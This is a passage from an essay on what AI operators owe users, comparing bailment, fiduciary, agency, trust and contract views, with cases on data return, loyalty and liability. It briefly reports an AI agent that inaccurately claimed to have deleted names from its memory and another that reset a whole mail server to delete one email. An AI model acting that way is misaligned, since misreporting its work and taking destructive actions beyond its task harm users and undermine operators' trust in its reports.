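### Giving it back

Returning a car is simpler than returning stored data or a password. Grimmelmann and Mulligan argue that the holder of stored data need not keep it forever but must let the owner copy it out. An operator that hands back a password still knows it, so the operator has to delete its copy and end the agent's access, and the user should then change the password.

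Louis Thyroff, an insurance agent, leased computer equipment from the insurer Nationwide and kept personal emails and customer records on its system. When Nationwide ended his contract, as it was entitled to do, it took back the equipment and cut off his access. In 2007 New York's highest court held that he could sue for conversion of the records. Nationwide's ownership of the machines did not determine who owned what Thyroff had stored on them. By the same reasoning, an operator entitled to end a service, after giving whatever notice it owes, may still not be entitled to keep what the user left there.

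Accumulated memory is harder to treat as a bailment, because the user never handed it over as such. The care system built its record of the man's medicines and habits as it went along. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a US Supreme Court case about police searches, concerned a similar record. Google's Location History service logged the position of a user's phone about every two minutes. Although Google's software made the log, the majority thought users reasonably regard it as their own, like their emails and photographs. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for different reasons, called the log Okello Chatrie's personal property, partly because Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete it.

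The care record would pass Gorsuch's test if the man had similar controls. But an operator could then avoid the duty by not providing any. Morally, the man's claim to a usable copy should not depend on which controls the operator chose to provide. His claim covers what a replacement system would need to know about him, but not the model that produced the record.

### Explaining a loss

In 2012 a shipping company carried bagged Colombian coffee to Bremen in 20 unventilated containers. Coffee beans give off moisture on the way to a colder climate, so the company's contractors had lined the containers with absorbent paper. Water still damaged the bags in 18 of the containers. The evidence at trial did not establish exactly how much paper the contractors had used or should have used, so the result could depend on which side had the burden of proof.

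The UK Supreme Court's *Volcafe Ltd and others v Compania Sud Americana De Vapores SA* (2018) put the burden of proof on the carrier. A bailee does not have to show exactly how the damage happened, but it must prove either that it took reasonable care or that any carelessness did not cause the loss. Lord Sumption explained that courts have defended this rule because the bailee has the goods, and others may be unable to account for what went wrong. Holt kept the stricter rule for common carriers of goods in 1703 for a similar reason. He feared that a carrier could conspire with thieves and the owner would never be able to prove it.

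The most useful thing bailment adds to the carrier view is a shift in the burden of proof. The New York bus passenger in *Boyd* had to prove that the company knew, or should have known, about a loose metal strap. The coffee's owners only had to show that the bags were wet, and the bailee then had to explain the damage. The two courts were applying the law of different countries, but it is hard to see a moral reason for giving cargo owners a better rule than passengers. If the burden shifts because only one side has the evidence, it should also shift for an injured robotaxi passenger.

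Under this approach, an operator that lost a user's files would have to show that it had tested the agent, restricted its permissions and kept backups. It could not simply reply that the agent had behaved unpredictably. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads a California statute as rejecting the idea that an AI system's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability.

The owner must first show what she handed over. The coffee's owners had bills of lading, receipts that recorded the cargo's condition when it was loaded. An agent could make a similar record before it starts work by listing the files and balances it is about to work on.

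### An agent that stops halfway

Suppose a photographer asks an agent to move 12,000 files from one storage service to another, deleting the originals as it goes, and to send $40,000 to a new bank in four equal payments. The agent fails partway through.

| What | Where it is now | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 files | New service only | Check that they open |
| 150 files | Both services | Leave both copies alone |
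| 50 files | Operator's temporary storage only | Keep them safe and deliver them |
| 4,800 files | Old service only | Make sure that deletion has stopped |
| $10,000 | New bank | Confirm that it arrived |
| $10,000 | In transit | Supply the payment reference and help trace it |
| $20,000 | Old bank | Send nothing without a fresh instruction |
| Passwords | Operator's systems | Delete them once the photographer has regained control |

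Strict bailment probably covers only the 50 files in the operator's own storage. The storage services hold the rest, and the banks owe the money. But the operator has the best record of what happened, and it can make matters worse while it keeps the passwords. Its duty to explain should therefore extend to everything the agent touched.

The files should normally go back to the photographer, but some of them may not be his. Suppose a client sent him scans of old family pictures to restore, and the only remaining copies are among the 50 files. The English Court of Appeal decided a similar case in 1965. A furrier had sent a customer's mink stole to a firm of cleaners, and one of their employees stole it. The court held the cleaners liable to the customer even though she had no contract with them. By analogy, the operator also owes the client a duty to take care of her pictures, and should not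 release them to anyone else merely because a request came from the photographer's account.

Several companies may each hold part of the job. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that an agent's behaviour depends on who trained the model, who runs it, who developed the application and who supplies its tools. Each company should be responsible for its own part, as with the robotaxi firms, while the operator the photographer dealt with should collect the parts.

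A bailee normally returns a thing in the condition it arrived in or the condition the parties agreed on. A half-moved archive is in neither condition. Reversing everything can cause harm. For example, pulling back $10,000 that has already arrived could leave a bill unpaid. Finishing the job is also risky while nobody knows why the agent failed. The best default is to stop deleting, preserve every copy, send the photographer a full list and let him decide what to do next.

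If the 7,000 files at the new service have lost their dates and folders, the operator has not finished returning them. Grimmelmann and Mulligan would treat leaving an owner with less usable data as a possible interference with his property, though a lesser wrong than destroying the data.

### The case for treating data as bailed property

Courts have not settled whether anyone can be a bailee of data. In *Carpenter*, police had obtained records of a phone's movements from a phone company. Older cases held that people lose constitutional protection for information they share with a third party. Justice Gorsuch disagreed, writing that "[e]ntrusting your stuff to others is a bailment" and that owners keep their rights in what they entrust. The Supreme Court had said in 1878 that sealed letters remained protected in the post, and he thought email was protected too.

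Gorsuch also suggested that people may be involuntary bailors when modern life gives them little choice but to store data with a company. He compared them to the owner of a car that the police have impounded. On this view, dependent users who had no real alternative to handing over their property have not given up their claim to it.

However, no other justice joined that dissent, and Gorsuch thought Timothy Carpenter had forfeited the argument by failing to develop it. In *Chatrie* he reused the examples of the valet and the dog, without the word "bailment", and again wrote alone. Both cases were about what the police may search, and neither decided what a company owes the people whose data it stores.

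In *The New Bailments*, D'Onfro (2022) argues that cloud storage can create a bailment because customers expect the company to keep their data reasonably safe, just as they would expect for physical belongings. Under her view, the parties could adjust the relationship by contract but not remove the duty of care entirely. Most of the 58 cloud storage contracts she collected disclaimed any liability for lost data, which is inconsistent with that duty. She attributes the lack of court decisions partly to arbitration.

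The few American decisions on personal data conflict. In 2012 a federal court in California rejected a bailment claim after a breach of Sony's gaming network, a ruling criticised by Weitz & Luxenberg, a law firm that represents claimants. In 2023 a federal court in Indiana was more receptive and repeated Gorsuch's sentence about entrusting one's stuff. Law Journal Newsletters' *Yes, You Are My Data's Keeper* (2023) said this could lead to a major shift if other courts followed.

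Hardly anyone seems to have applied bailment to AI agents. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that courts will rely on agency law, product liability, contract and statute. *AI Agents are not ready* cites a growing body of work on agency law but questions whether the comparison holds. The law firm Offit Kurman discusses bailment and AI together, but its subject is protecting customer data from AI-enabled attacks. Treating an agent's operator as a bailee is therefore a proposal by analogy, not existing law.

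### Copies, control and disclaimers

The most serious objection is that data can be in two places at once. The rules of bailment developed around things that only one party can hold at a time, such as a car left with a valet. In *Getting Possessive About Data*, Newman (2024) accepts that digital files could be objects of property, but argues that the logic of possession breaks down when people can use a file without holding it exclusively.

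The objection is much weaker when the operator has the only usable copy, as it does with the photographer's 50 files and probably with the man's care record. Those users are as badly off as an owner whose car is stuck in an automated garage. When the user has a good copy of her own, there is little left to return, and she may instead fear that the operator's copy will leak. Bailment is a poor guide to that problem because getting a file back does not make it secret again. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues more generally in *Privacy as Property?* that property rights are the wrong way to protect privacy.

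It is also unclear what the bailee of a file possesses. The legal scholars Michels and Millard proposed property rights at the "logical layer", the level at which a computer treats something as a file, as distinct from the physical hardware and the content. *Data Objects* (2024) argues against this. Grimmelmann and Mulligan also think the file is the wrong unit. If a hacker copies a video, uploads the copy and deletes the original, the original file is gone but the owner has lost almost nothing. For the moral question, it may be enough to ask who can restore the user's access and who can prevent it. Sometimes the answer will include several companies.

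Operators can also try to contract out of the bailment relationship. In the terms that Grimmelmann and Mulligan examined, Dropbox told customers that "Your Stuff is yours", but offered the service "as is" and tried to exclude liability for lost data. Grimmelmann and Mulligan would enforce some disclaimers and not others, depending on factors such as fairness and bargaining power.

In *Volcafe*, the UK Supreme Court recounted how shipowners in the late nineteenth century tried to limit their responsibility for cargo, and how countries including the United States and Australia responded by trying to impose a legal minimum. The Hague Rules, an international code for sea carriage, later standardised carriers' duties and voided clauses that excused negligence below that standard. A comparable minimum for AI operators would let them set storage limits and prices but not excuse themselves for carelessly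 destroying a user's only copy.

### What bailment leaves out

Bailment protects what people own, and people are not their own property. If Lu Guanggu had sent a suitcase across Wuhan alone in the car, the operator would have had to deliver it or explain what happened to it. Unlike a suitcase, Lu could be frightened, change his mind about the trip and need someone to talk to while he waited.

The duty of return fits patients especially badly. A hospital that discharges a patient in the same condition in which he arrived has usually failed him. The man with the care system would have a similar complaint if the operator sent him a perfect copy of his records but nobody reminded him to take his pills.

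Bailment covers only part of what the operator owes, even to the woman whose agent sold her shares and cancelled her lease. The money from the shares is hers, and she can demand a record of every step. But the lease was an agreement with her landlord, which the operator never held and cannot return. Bailment also doesn't settle whether the agent should have cancelled the lease before paying the deposit on the new flat. That was a matter of judgment, and an operator can account for all her files and money even if its agent judged badly.

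## The fiduciary view: whoever decides for others must be loyal to them

An AI agent cancelled a woman's lease before paying the deposit on her new flat. She had left the order of those steps to the software, and so to the operator that ran it. On the fiduciary view, an operator that makes decisions for a user must make them competently and in the user's interest, not its own.

Loyalty is a separate requirement from competence. Cancelling the lease too early was incompetent. Suppose the agent could also have sold her shares through either of two brokers, and the operator had set it to prefer the one that paid a commission. That choice would be disloyal even if the sale went perfectly. Ordinary commercial morality lets a company look after itself as long as it is honest and keeps its contracts. But in *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a 1928 New York case, Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the law holds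 a trustee to "something stricter than the morals of the market place". Daniel Solove quotes Cardozo with approval in TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*.

### When someone becomes a fiduciary

Some people become fiduciaries by taking on a recognised role. A trustee owes fiduciary duties as soon as she accepts the trust, however much the beneficiaries rely on her. Boine's *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (2023) lists company directors, partners, lawyers, doctors and money managers among the other widely accepted fiduciaries in American law.

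Other relationships become fiduciary because of how the parties behave. Some American courts have imposed fiduciary duties on friends, spouses, mortgage brokers and firms that develop other people's inventions. Boine uses the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's list of features that fiduciary relationships share. The fiduciary offers a service, usually one that requires expertise, and needs power or property to perform it. Handing them over is risky, and checking how the fiduciary uses them would be too burdensome for the other person.

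An AI agent with access to someone's bank account fits this description, but so does a garage that repairs brakes. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, the philosopher Lange (2026) argues that a fiduciary must also have undertaken, at least implicitly, to act in the other person's interest, and that the person must reasonably rely on this undertaking. Employers have a great deal of discretion over their workers' lives, but on this view they are not fiduciaries because they have given no such undertaking. A financial adviser undertakes to work out what would be good for the client, whereas a garage undertakes to mend the brakes.

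### Balkin's information fiduciaries

Doctors and lawyers may not use what their clients tell them against those clients. The American legal scholar Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, proposed a similar duty for online companies that hold sensitive personal information. He argued that without this duty, a company is a stranger to its users and owes them little beyond its terms of service, which it may reserve the right to change. He thought the duties should vary with the services companies provide and "the kinds of dependence they produce and encourage" in users, and that a small company could owe its users as much as a large one.

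Balkin restated the proposal in a 2020 essay whose abstract appears in barnoldlaw's *Fiduciaries* (2020). The companies would owe their users confidentiality, care and loyalty, and would have to ensure that anyone they shared the data with accepted the same duties.

Khan and Pozen (2019) used Balkin's main example, Facebook, against him in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. In *Symposium*, a shorter statement of their case, they point out that Facebook's directors already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and that what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. Only advertisers pay Facebook, so it has little economic reason to put users first. A doctor offers expert judgment about a particular person, whereas Facebook provides a communications network. Surveys also suggested that more than two-thirds of its users did not know it collected data to classify their interests,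 so it is hard to believe they had approved the terms of the relationship.

Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replied that company law creates no real conflict between shareholders and users. Delaware law, which governs Facebook, requires directors to pursue profit within the law. If the law required Facebook to be loyal to its users, directors who deliberately ignored that duty could be personally liable, however much money they made for shareholders. Tuch also argued that self-interest is a reason to impose fiduciary duties rather than an obstacle to them, and that asset managers already owe such duties despite similar conflicts.

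Tuch seems right about the law. But a company that earns its money from advertisers will still be tempted to interpret its duty to users narrowly, and outsiders will find this hard to detect. The objection is weaker when users pay the operator for a service meant to help them. The man who lives alone pays for his care system, so its operator has a commercial reason to please him, but also one to keep him from leaving. Khan and Pozen also feared that fiduciary duties would distract lawmakers from the market dominance that causes much of the harm. Balkin answered in 2020 that reformers need competition law as well, and that companies should have to let other firms' applications work with theirs.

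### Why an AI adviser may differ from Facebook

Balkin's proposal never took hold in law. Marks explained in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026) that digital platforms lack features that fiduciary law has always depended on. A social network does not pursue a defined purpose for any particular user, and its users do not really delegate anything to it. But companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, which encourages the kind of delegation and trust that was missing.

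Marks would have courts decide case by case whether fiduciary duties apply, based on how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation and how people rely on it. A system that tells a user it will look after her savings can therefore create a duty that the company's advertisements did not. The duty falls on the deployer, the company that put the system in front of the user. It covers only what the system took on, so a company that offers a medical chatbot does not become the user's doctor.

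Marks's spectrum runs from systems that companies deliberately sell for roles that fiduciaries traditionally fill to systems that users credit with an authority the systems never claimed. It helps with the difficulty for Goodin's theory posed by a man who arranges his medicines around a free general-purpose chatbot. His reliance alone would not make its operator his fiduciary, but the operator's position would change if the chatbot began telling him he could count on it for his doses.

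Marks thinks that American courts could apply this test without new legislation, and that companies should not be able to escape it through standard terms. No court appears to have adopted his account. Erickson (2026) states in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that a conversational AI system currently has no fiduciary duty to its users. An advertiser could pay for a recommendation without the user's knowledge.

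### Lange's argument for long-used assistants

Lange uses fiduciary theory to make a moral argument about assistants that people return to for weeks or months. He uses "developers" to mean whoever controls the system in use, which is normally the operator.

His argument begins with the discretion the operator keeps after a user signs up. The operator still decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes. These choices affect her mental health, her time and her ability to make decisions. She cannot protect herself against them, because she has no access to the training data or the tests and cannot check whether the assistant is working in her interest. Her reliance also grows as she tells the assistant about herself and adjusts it to her habits, and she may become attached to it. Each month she therefore has more to lose from a bad decision by the operator.

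Lange's argument also requires an undertaking by the operator, which he finds in the system's design. An assistant built to advise people or keep them company appears attentive and constant, and invites them to depend on it. He argues that this can commit the operator even if its contract says otherwise. The undertaking is stronger if the system offers emotional support or sensitive advice, encourages users to disclose a lot, or is meant for long use. Once the undertaking is strong enough, the operator owes all four fiduciary duties, which become more demanding as the user entrusts more to it. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant can cross this threshold after months of ordinary use, if the user has given it custom instructions and a store of personal information.

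The weakest part of this argument is the inference that an operator has undertaken to care for users because its system seems to care. Shop assistants are friendly, but few people think the shop must therefore put the customer's interests first. Lange can reply that a shop does not ask customers to rely on its judgment for months about matters they cannot check. That reply is convincing for a system sold to look after someone, but less so for a general assistant with a warm tone.

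His account also leaves out the robotaxi passenger in Wuhan, who was taking a single short ride. The woman moving flats would qualify if she had used her agent for months. If she had hired it for that one job, her claim to loyalty would have to rest on its acting for her.

### The four duties

Lange's duties cover different aspects of the operator's power. The examples below apply them to the man with the care system.

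| Duty | What it governs | A possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Whose interests the operator's decisions serve | Lengthening his evening conversations to keep him subscribed, although they cost him sleep |
| Care | The knowledge and competence behind those decisions | Never checking whether long-term users are losing touch with other people |
| Good faith | The grounds on which the operator uses its authority | Changing the system's personality to promote the company's own idea of a good old age |
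| Candour | What the operator tells him | Letting the system promise to be there always when the company may close it next year |

The duty of loyalty allows an operator to make money, but not by sacrificing the user's interests to its own. The duty of care includes an obligation to investigate. A user who reads one conversation at a time may not notice that she has become more isolated or deluded over several months. The operator could find that pattern in the records of many users. Lange holds that an operator that could look and does not is in breach, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

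An operator might try to avoid this obligation by building a system that prevents the operator from seeing such patterns. Lange accepts that limit if the purpose is to protect users' privacy, but not if it is to stay ignorant. He also admits that an operator has to watch users more closely to learn what they cannot see for themselves, which gives the operator still more power over them.

The operator should be candid with users for as long as they use the system. It should not let the system express commitments that the company will not keep, and it should announce important changes in time for users to decide what to do. A warning on the first day may not be enough. Lange gives the example of a system that flatters people. Users forget the warning or assume that today's compliment is sincere, so the system has to stop flattering them.

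### A breach without harm

A trustee who invests the trust's money in a business she personally profits from breaches her duty even if the investment does well. Lange applies the same rule to AI, so an operator is disloyal if it lets its interest in keeping users engaged shape how an assistant answers them, even if no one is worse off.

In the example of the two brokers, suppose the commission was $30 and the woman got the best price available. She lost nothing, but the operator chose the broker for the wrong reason, and she got a good price only because the broker that paid the operator happened to be the better one. Boine lists a rule that a fiduciary may not keep the profit from a conflicted transaction. Under that rule, the operator would have to give up the $30.

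Such a strict rule is useful in practice because the woman cannot compare the sale she got with the one a loyal agent would have made. If she had to prove a loss, she would face the same difficulty as the New York bus passenger who had to show what the company knew about a loose strap. Under a rule against the conflict itself, she would have to prove only that the commission influenced the agent's settings, though she would still need the operator's records to do so.

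Lange concludes from this rule that commercial assistants already have a conflict of loyalty if measures of retention or revenue influence how their makers optimise them. He says a company must stop the activity if it can neither remove such a conflict nor keep it from affecting its judgment. Feedback that tracks real benefit to users creates no conflict, in his view. Relying on satisfaction scores is at first only a question of competence, but it becomes disloyal when the operator knows the scores are misleading and doesn't correct them because that would reduce engagement.

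### A well-meant change that breaches good faith

In Lange's most original example, an operator with no selfish motive decides that people would be better off with an assistant that resisted their requests more often. It goes ahead even though it predicts from its own figures that engagement will fall. It announces the change beforehand and explains that it is acting for users' welfare. The update overrides the settings of some users who had carefully set up the old version to work with them in a particular way.

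Lange finds a breach of good faith, even though the operator has been loyal (the change costs it money), has not been careless (it has missed no pattern of harm) and has been open. People signed up for an assistant, not for the company's view of how they ought to live. Lange compares the operator to a trustee who invests competently and profitably but lets her own ideology guide her choices. Even if the operator is right about what is good for users, it has exceeded the authority they gave it.

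Not every account of good faith supports this. Boine describes the duty as acting in what the fiduciary perceives to be the beneficiary's best interests, and Lange's operator did that. The comparison with the trustee is also imperfect, because her ideology had nothing to do with the beneficiary, whereas the operator was thinking of its users. On Boine's definition, the complaint would have to be a different but still serious one, that the operator failed to respect people's choices.

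A further problem arises when the old version flattered people. Lange thinks that optimising a system in a way that produces flattery can breach loyalty, and that the flattery itself breaches candour. An update that makes the assistant disagree more often could therefore be a required repair or an unauthorised attempt to improve people, depending on the operator's reason for it, though users would see the same update either way. Lange's practical proposals, which partly address this, include written reasons that outsiders can review, stronger justification for changes based on the operator's view of welfare, and settings that leave the choice to users where possible. He also allows changes that the law requires or that protect children and other people, provided that safety is the real reason.

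The example is more convincing when the user is dependent. Someone with a good alternative can read the announcement and leave. The man living alone would learn from the operator's advance notice what was coming, but he wouldn't have much choice about it.

### Agency without control

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines an agent as acting subject to the control of the person it represents, the principal. Agency may therefore not fit software that acts on someone's behalf, though it looks like the obvious legal category. In *Defining agency and its scope* (2015), DeMott, who was the Restatement's reporter, explains that no agency exists without that control. The principal can keep giving new instructions, and the agent must interpret them as the principal would now wish. This makes the agent an extension of the principal, whereas some other fiduciaries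 are substitutes who decide for the beneficiary.

In 2013 the US Supreme Court relied on this requirement in *Hollingsworth v. Perry*. California's officials had declined to defend a ballot measure that ended same-sex couples' right to marry, so the measure's sponsors claimed they could defend it as agents of the state. The Court rejected this claim, partly because the sponsors "answer to no one". A user who cannot correct her AI system is in a similar position to the people of California, whom the sponsors claimed to represent but did not have to obey.

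If agency were the only route to fiduciary duties, operators could avoid them by removing users' controls. That would be perverse, because people need loyalty most when they have no other protection. The law leaves some room to avoid this result. The Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, treats a right to control as enough for agency. The woman who hired the agent to arrange her move keeps that right even if the stop button fails. American states also recognise durable powers of attorney, which let an agent continue to act after the principal has lost the mental capacity to supervise it. The passenger's case is harder, because the operator never gave her a right to direct the driving.

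Even where agency law applies, its usual safeguards may be weak. Kolt (2026) uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, including discretion, loyalty and unequal information, but doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will control software whose decisions are uninterpretable and too fast for people to follow.

### Trustees and guardians

A trustee holds property for other people's benefit and does not take orders from them. Greenleaf Trust's *A Trustee is Not the Beneficiary's Agent* (2024) quotes the American Law Institute's summary of trust law, which says that the beneficiary has no general control over the trustee but can compel the trustee to deal with the property for the beneficiary's benefit and according to the terms of the trust. Greenleaf Trust's *Trusts, Agency and the Ability to Delegate* quotes another passage, which says that the beneficiary cannot dismiss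 her fiduciaries and, in a typical family trust, cannot sell her interest and leave.

A dependent user is in a very similar position. Trust law gives the beneficiary a duty she can enforce in place of the control she lacks, and her lack of control does not reduce what the trustee owes her. If the trustee becomes insolvent, beneficiaries also have a claim to the trust's property ahead of the trustee's creditors. A user whose files or money are with a failing operator would want the same protection.

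Other parts of trust law fit badly. Greenleaf Trust notes that a trustee must take legal title to the assets, whereas an AI agent's operator usually gets a password and a care system's operator gets a routine to look after. Trusts also don't guarantee that a dispute will be heard in court. In one of Greenleaf Trust's examples, a trustee hires an architect to design a deck for a family's holiday home, and a family member falls off it. If he sues the architect for breach of contract, he must go to arbitration, even though he never agreed to it, because the trustee signed a contract that required it.

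Guardianship avoids the problem of title, because guardians look after people as well as property. Erickson includes parents and guardians among existing fiduciaries and observes that we expect them to pursue a child's best interests but not to be perfect. The comparison suits a user with advanced dementia, who may need someone to decide for her. But the operator should not take that role merely because it runs the software. A parent has a prior relationship with the child, and a court can choose and supervise an adult's guardian, whereas an operator would be appointing itself.

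For most dependent users, guardianship would give the operator too much power. The man living alone is competent. He wants the system to remind him about his medicines, not to decide whether he should drink wine with dinner. An operator that saw itself as his guardian would tend to make the sort of change Lange objects to.

The most suitable model combines the agent's obedience with the trustee's independent duty. The user sets the terms early in a task, much as the creator of a trust does. While she can still give instructions, the operator should follow them within the limits of law and safety. When she no longer can, the operator should carry out the purpose she set and make only the decisions that purpose requires. DeMott mentions an existing legal role that combines the two, the agent-trustee, whom the trust's creator or beneficiaries can control. Applying this role to AI operators is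 a moral proposal, not current law.

Under this model, the operator in the unfinished move could hold the proceeds from the shares and ask the woman what to do. If it could not reach her before the deposit was due, it could pay the deposit, because she had already asked for that. It could not decide that a cheaper flat would suit her better.

### Loyalty when several companies are in charge

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues object that agency law assumes one agent who serves one principal, whereas several companies, which may want different things, shape what an AI agent does. The user can neither see nor change most of the parts involved. Cheong and colleagues also argue that legal liability cannot deter the software, because it has no money or reputation to lose.

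The point about deterrence is not an objection to duties on companies. Erickson places the duty of loyalty on the firms that design and deploy the system, which answers the related complaint that a mere tool cannot be loyal. Lange would divide the duties according to control, so that whoever sets the training objectives must do so loyally and whoever decides on updates must do so in good faith. Marks would hold the deployer responsible first. These proposals are compatible, because the deployer can answer to the user and then pursue the other firms. Cheong and colleagues themselves cite the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as a law that coordinates the responsibilities of advisers, brokers and the firms that hold clients' assets.

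Proving who was responsible is harder. Without internal logs, outsiders cannot tell whether a harmful act resulted from poor testing, a known risk or a deliberate trade-off. Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof to companies that control the evidence, much as the law of bailment does.

Their examples also show why an operator should not rely on the software to explain itself. One agent told a researcher it had deleted some names from its memory. It had removed them from a permanent file, but they were still in the material it was using for the session. Another agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email. An operator that owes users candour should give them a record of what the system did, taken from its logs, as well as the system's own account.

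Cheong and colleagues also warn that an AI agent completely loyal to its user might ignore safety rules and help the user commit crimes. Human fiduciaries already have limits on their loyalty. A lawyer, for example, must be loyal to her client but may not forge evidence for him.

### Are fiduciary duties just contract terms?

The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1993 that fiduciary duties are default terms of a contract, which courts supply based on what the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained over them. On this view, loyalty has no special moral status, and an operator and its users should be free to agree to less of it. Lange mentions the dispute but does not try to settle it.

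DeMott answers that the law treats these duties differently from other default terms. It sets them for agents in general, not by guessing what a particular principal and agent would have wanted, and makes them harder to change. A person can agree to an ordinary contract without knowing every important fact. But to excuse an agent's disloyalty, she must consent to a specific act or a type of act that she could reasonably expect, and the agent must first deal fairly with her and disclose the facts that would affect her decision. A line in the terms of service about "payments from partners" would hardly meet that standard if the operator had secretly told its agent to prefer one broker.

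Whichever theory is correct, the main limit on the operator is the requirement to get specific consent. That requirement is even harder to meet when the user depends on the system. A man's consent to new conflicts of interest means little if refusing would cut off his medicine reminders that evening.

But the contractual theory is right that an operator can legitimately offer a narrow service. DeMott says that the parties' agreement fixes the scope of what the agent undertakes, so a company that sells medicine reminders need not advise on investments. Under Marks's test, a court would also look at what the system told the user. If the reminder service starts recommending pension funds, a disclaimer of financial advice in its terms should not protect the company.

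### Users who did not choose the system

Lange limits his argument to voluntary use and says it does not resolve the questions raised by institutional, employment and dependency settings. That is a large gap for dependent users, although the argument still covers some of them. The man living alone chose his care system, and his operator's undertaking still held after leaving became difficult. But when a hospital chooses the system for a patient, the operator may have made its promises only to the hospital.

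Trusteeship can extend the argument to users who did not choose the operator. A child who inherits through a trust usually did not choose the trustee and may not know that the trust exists, yet the trustee owes the child loyalty because the trustee accepted power over the child's interests. An operator that agrees to run a system for a hospital's patients likewise accepts power over people it knows will depend on it, so it should owe them loyalty within that role, whoever signed the contract. That loyalty would not give patients a say in whether the operator should have this power at all.

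## The contract view: clear terms, competition and ordinary liability are enough

On the contract view, users seldom need an operator to owe them fiduciary duties that they never bargained for. A woman who orders a robotaxi sees the fare and the terms before she accepts, and she can try another company next time. If carelessness or a defect injures her, she can claim compensation like anyone else. The operator must keep its agreements, tell the truth and take reasonable care, but it owes her no extra duties as a carrier, bailee or fiduciary.

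### The price of stricter duties

The best argument for this view is that users pay for the duties meant to protect them. If a safety rule raises fares, some people will no longer be able to afford to ride and so won't benefit from it. Those who cannot drive have the most to lose. *Regulating Robotaxis*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review* (April 2026), says robotaxis could serve some people who cannot drive because of a disability or a low income, although it notes that human drivers have so far met passengers' varied needs better.

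Other riders would go back to their own cars. *Regulating Robotaxis* warns that burdens placed only on automated driving push people towards conventional driving. The article discusses pollution, congestion and similar harms and leaves traffic injuries aside, but its reasoning also applies to safety duties.

Suppose people take 100 million robotaxi trips a year, with 100 serious injuries, and the same trips in ordinary cars would cause 400. A new duty halves the injury rate in robotaxis but raises fares, so a fifth of the trips move to ordinary cars. The remaining 80 million robotaxi trips cause 40 injuries and the 20 million car trips cause 80, which raises the total to 120. In this example, the duty reduces total injuries only if fewer than one in seven trips move to ordinary cars.

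An expensive duty can therefore backfire if robotaxis really are safer. A cheap duty, such as employing enough people to answer stranded passengers' calls, probably won't, because it is unlikely to send a fifth of passengers back to driving. *Regulating Robotaxis* also favors imposing costs on all forms of travel, and singling out robotaxis only where nothing broader is possible.

The second argument for the contract view is that users should be free to accept less protection for a lower price. Someone may prefer a $10 ride with a small risk of a long delay to a $13 ride with guaranteed rescue, and a uniform duty to guarantee rescue would take away the cheaper ride. A similar claim is that clients should be free to accept less loyalty from a fiduciary. Strict duties may also keep small companies out of the market. A start-up might never sell a care system if it first had to guarantee ten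 years of service.

### How product liability treats a missing control

For injuries, the contract view relies on negligence and product liability. A negligence claim concerns what the operator did, such as leaving its phones unstaffed. If a car has no stop control, or its default response to a lost connection is dangerous, the passenger can also claim that the design was defective.

In Stanford Law School's *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets* (2023), the tort scholar Robert Rabin explains that the plaintiff in a design case must show a "reasonable alternative design" that was feasible and could have reduced or prevented the harm.

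Suppose a robotaxi loses its connection and stops in a fast lane, where a lorry hits it and injures the passenger. The car has no stop button, but one would not have helped her. Her better claim is that the software should have steered to the roadside by default. She would need evidence that engineers could have built this feature at a reasonable cost, that it would not have created worse dangers, such as cars with faulty sensors crossing traffic, and that it would probably have got her out of the lorry's way. The missing button would matter more to a passenger whose car kept driving towards a flooded road.

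A competitor's product can help prove that a design is feasible. Waymo (2023) mentions a "pullover button" and an in-car help button in its terms of service, so a robotaxi company that provided neither would struggle to argue that nobody could build them.

Rabin expects such cases to become harder, even though the cars record so much data. The dispute will be about whether better software was possible, and automated updates complicate it further. He thinks judges and juries are poorly equipped to decide. California law makes the plaintiff's task somewhat easier. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once she proves that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

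In 2018, Rabin and Kenneth Abraham proposed instead that once automated vehicles make up a substantial share of traffic, manufacturers should pay into a federal fund that compensates people for bodily injuries without proof of a defect. The fund would replace the ordinary liability that the contract view depends on, though it would not require heightened care.

Liability for defective products also does little for people who lose only money or time. The woman whose agent cancelled her lease too early can easily describe a better default, which is to ask before any step that cannot be undone. But product liability generally covers injury and property damage, not purely financial loss, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. She would probably have to rely on her contract.

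### What users agree to

Waymo's general terms for its robotaxi service (October 2023 version) and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) show what such a contract may be worth. OpenAI's terms apply to individuals who use its AI assistant, ChatGPT, outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

| | Waymo | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General limit on liability | The fare for the ride | The past 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more |
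| Injury | No limit if Waymo's negligence or a defect caused it | No separate exception, but the limit applies only as far as the law allows |
| Disputes | Individual arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days | Individual arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days |
| Suspending a user | At any time, without notice | For a breach, a legal requirement or a risk of harm, with a right to appeal |
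| Ending the service | At any time, without notice | After advance notice, with a refund for unused prepaid services |
| Changing the terms | Normally at once, after notifying users | After 30 days' notice if the change seriously disadvantages users |

Waymo's exception for injuries matters, but it does not apply to the extent that the passenger's own acts caused the harm. If a stranded passenger got out into traffic and a car hit her, Waymo could try to blame her decision to leave.

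A passenger stranded but unhurt, like Lu Guanggu in Wuhan, could recover no more than the fare under these terms, and Waymo excludes the cost of finding another ride. Waymo also warns passengers that its cars may "function erratically or improperly" and may not take them to their destination.

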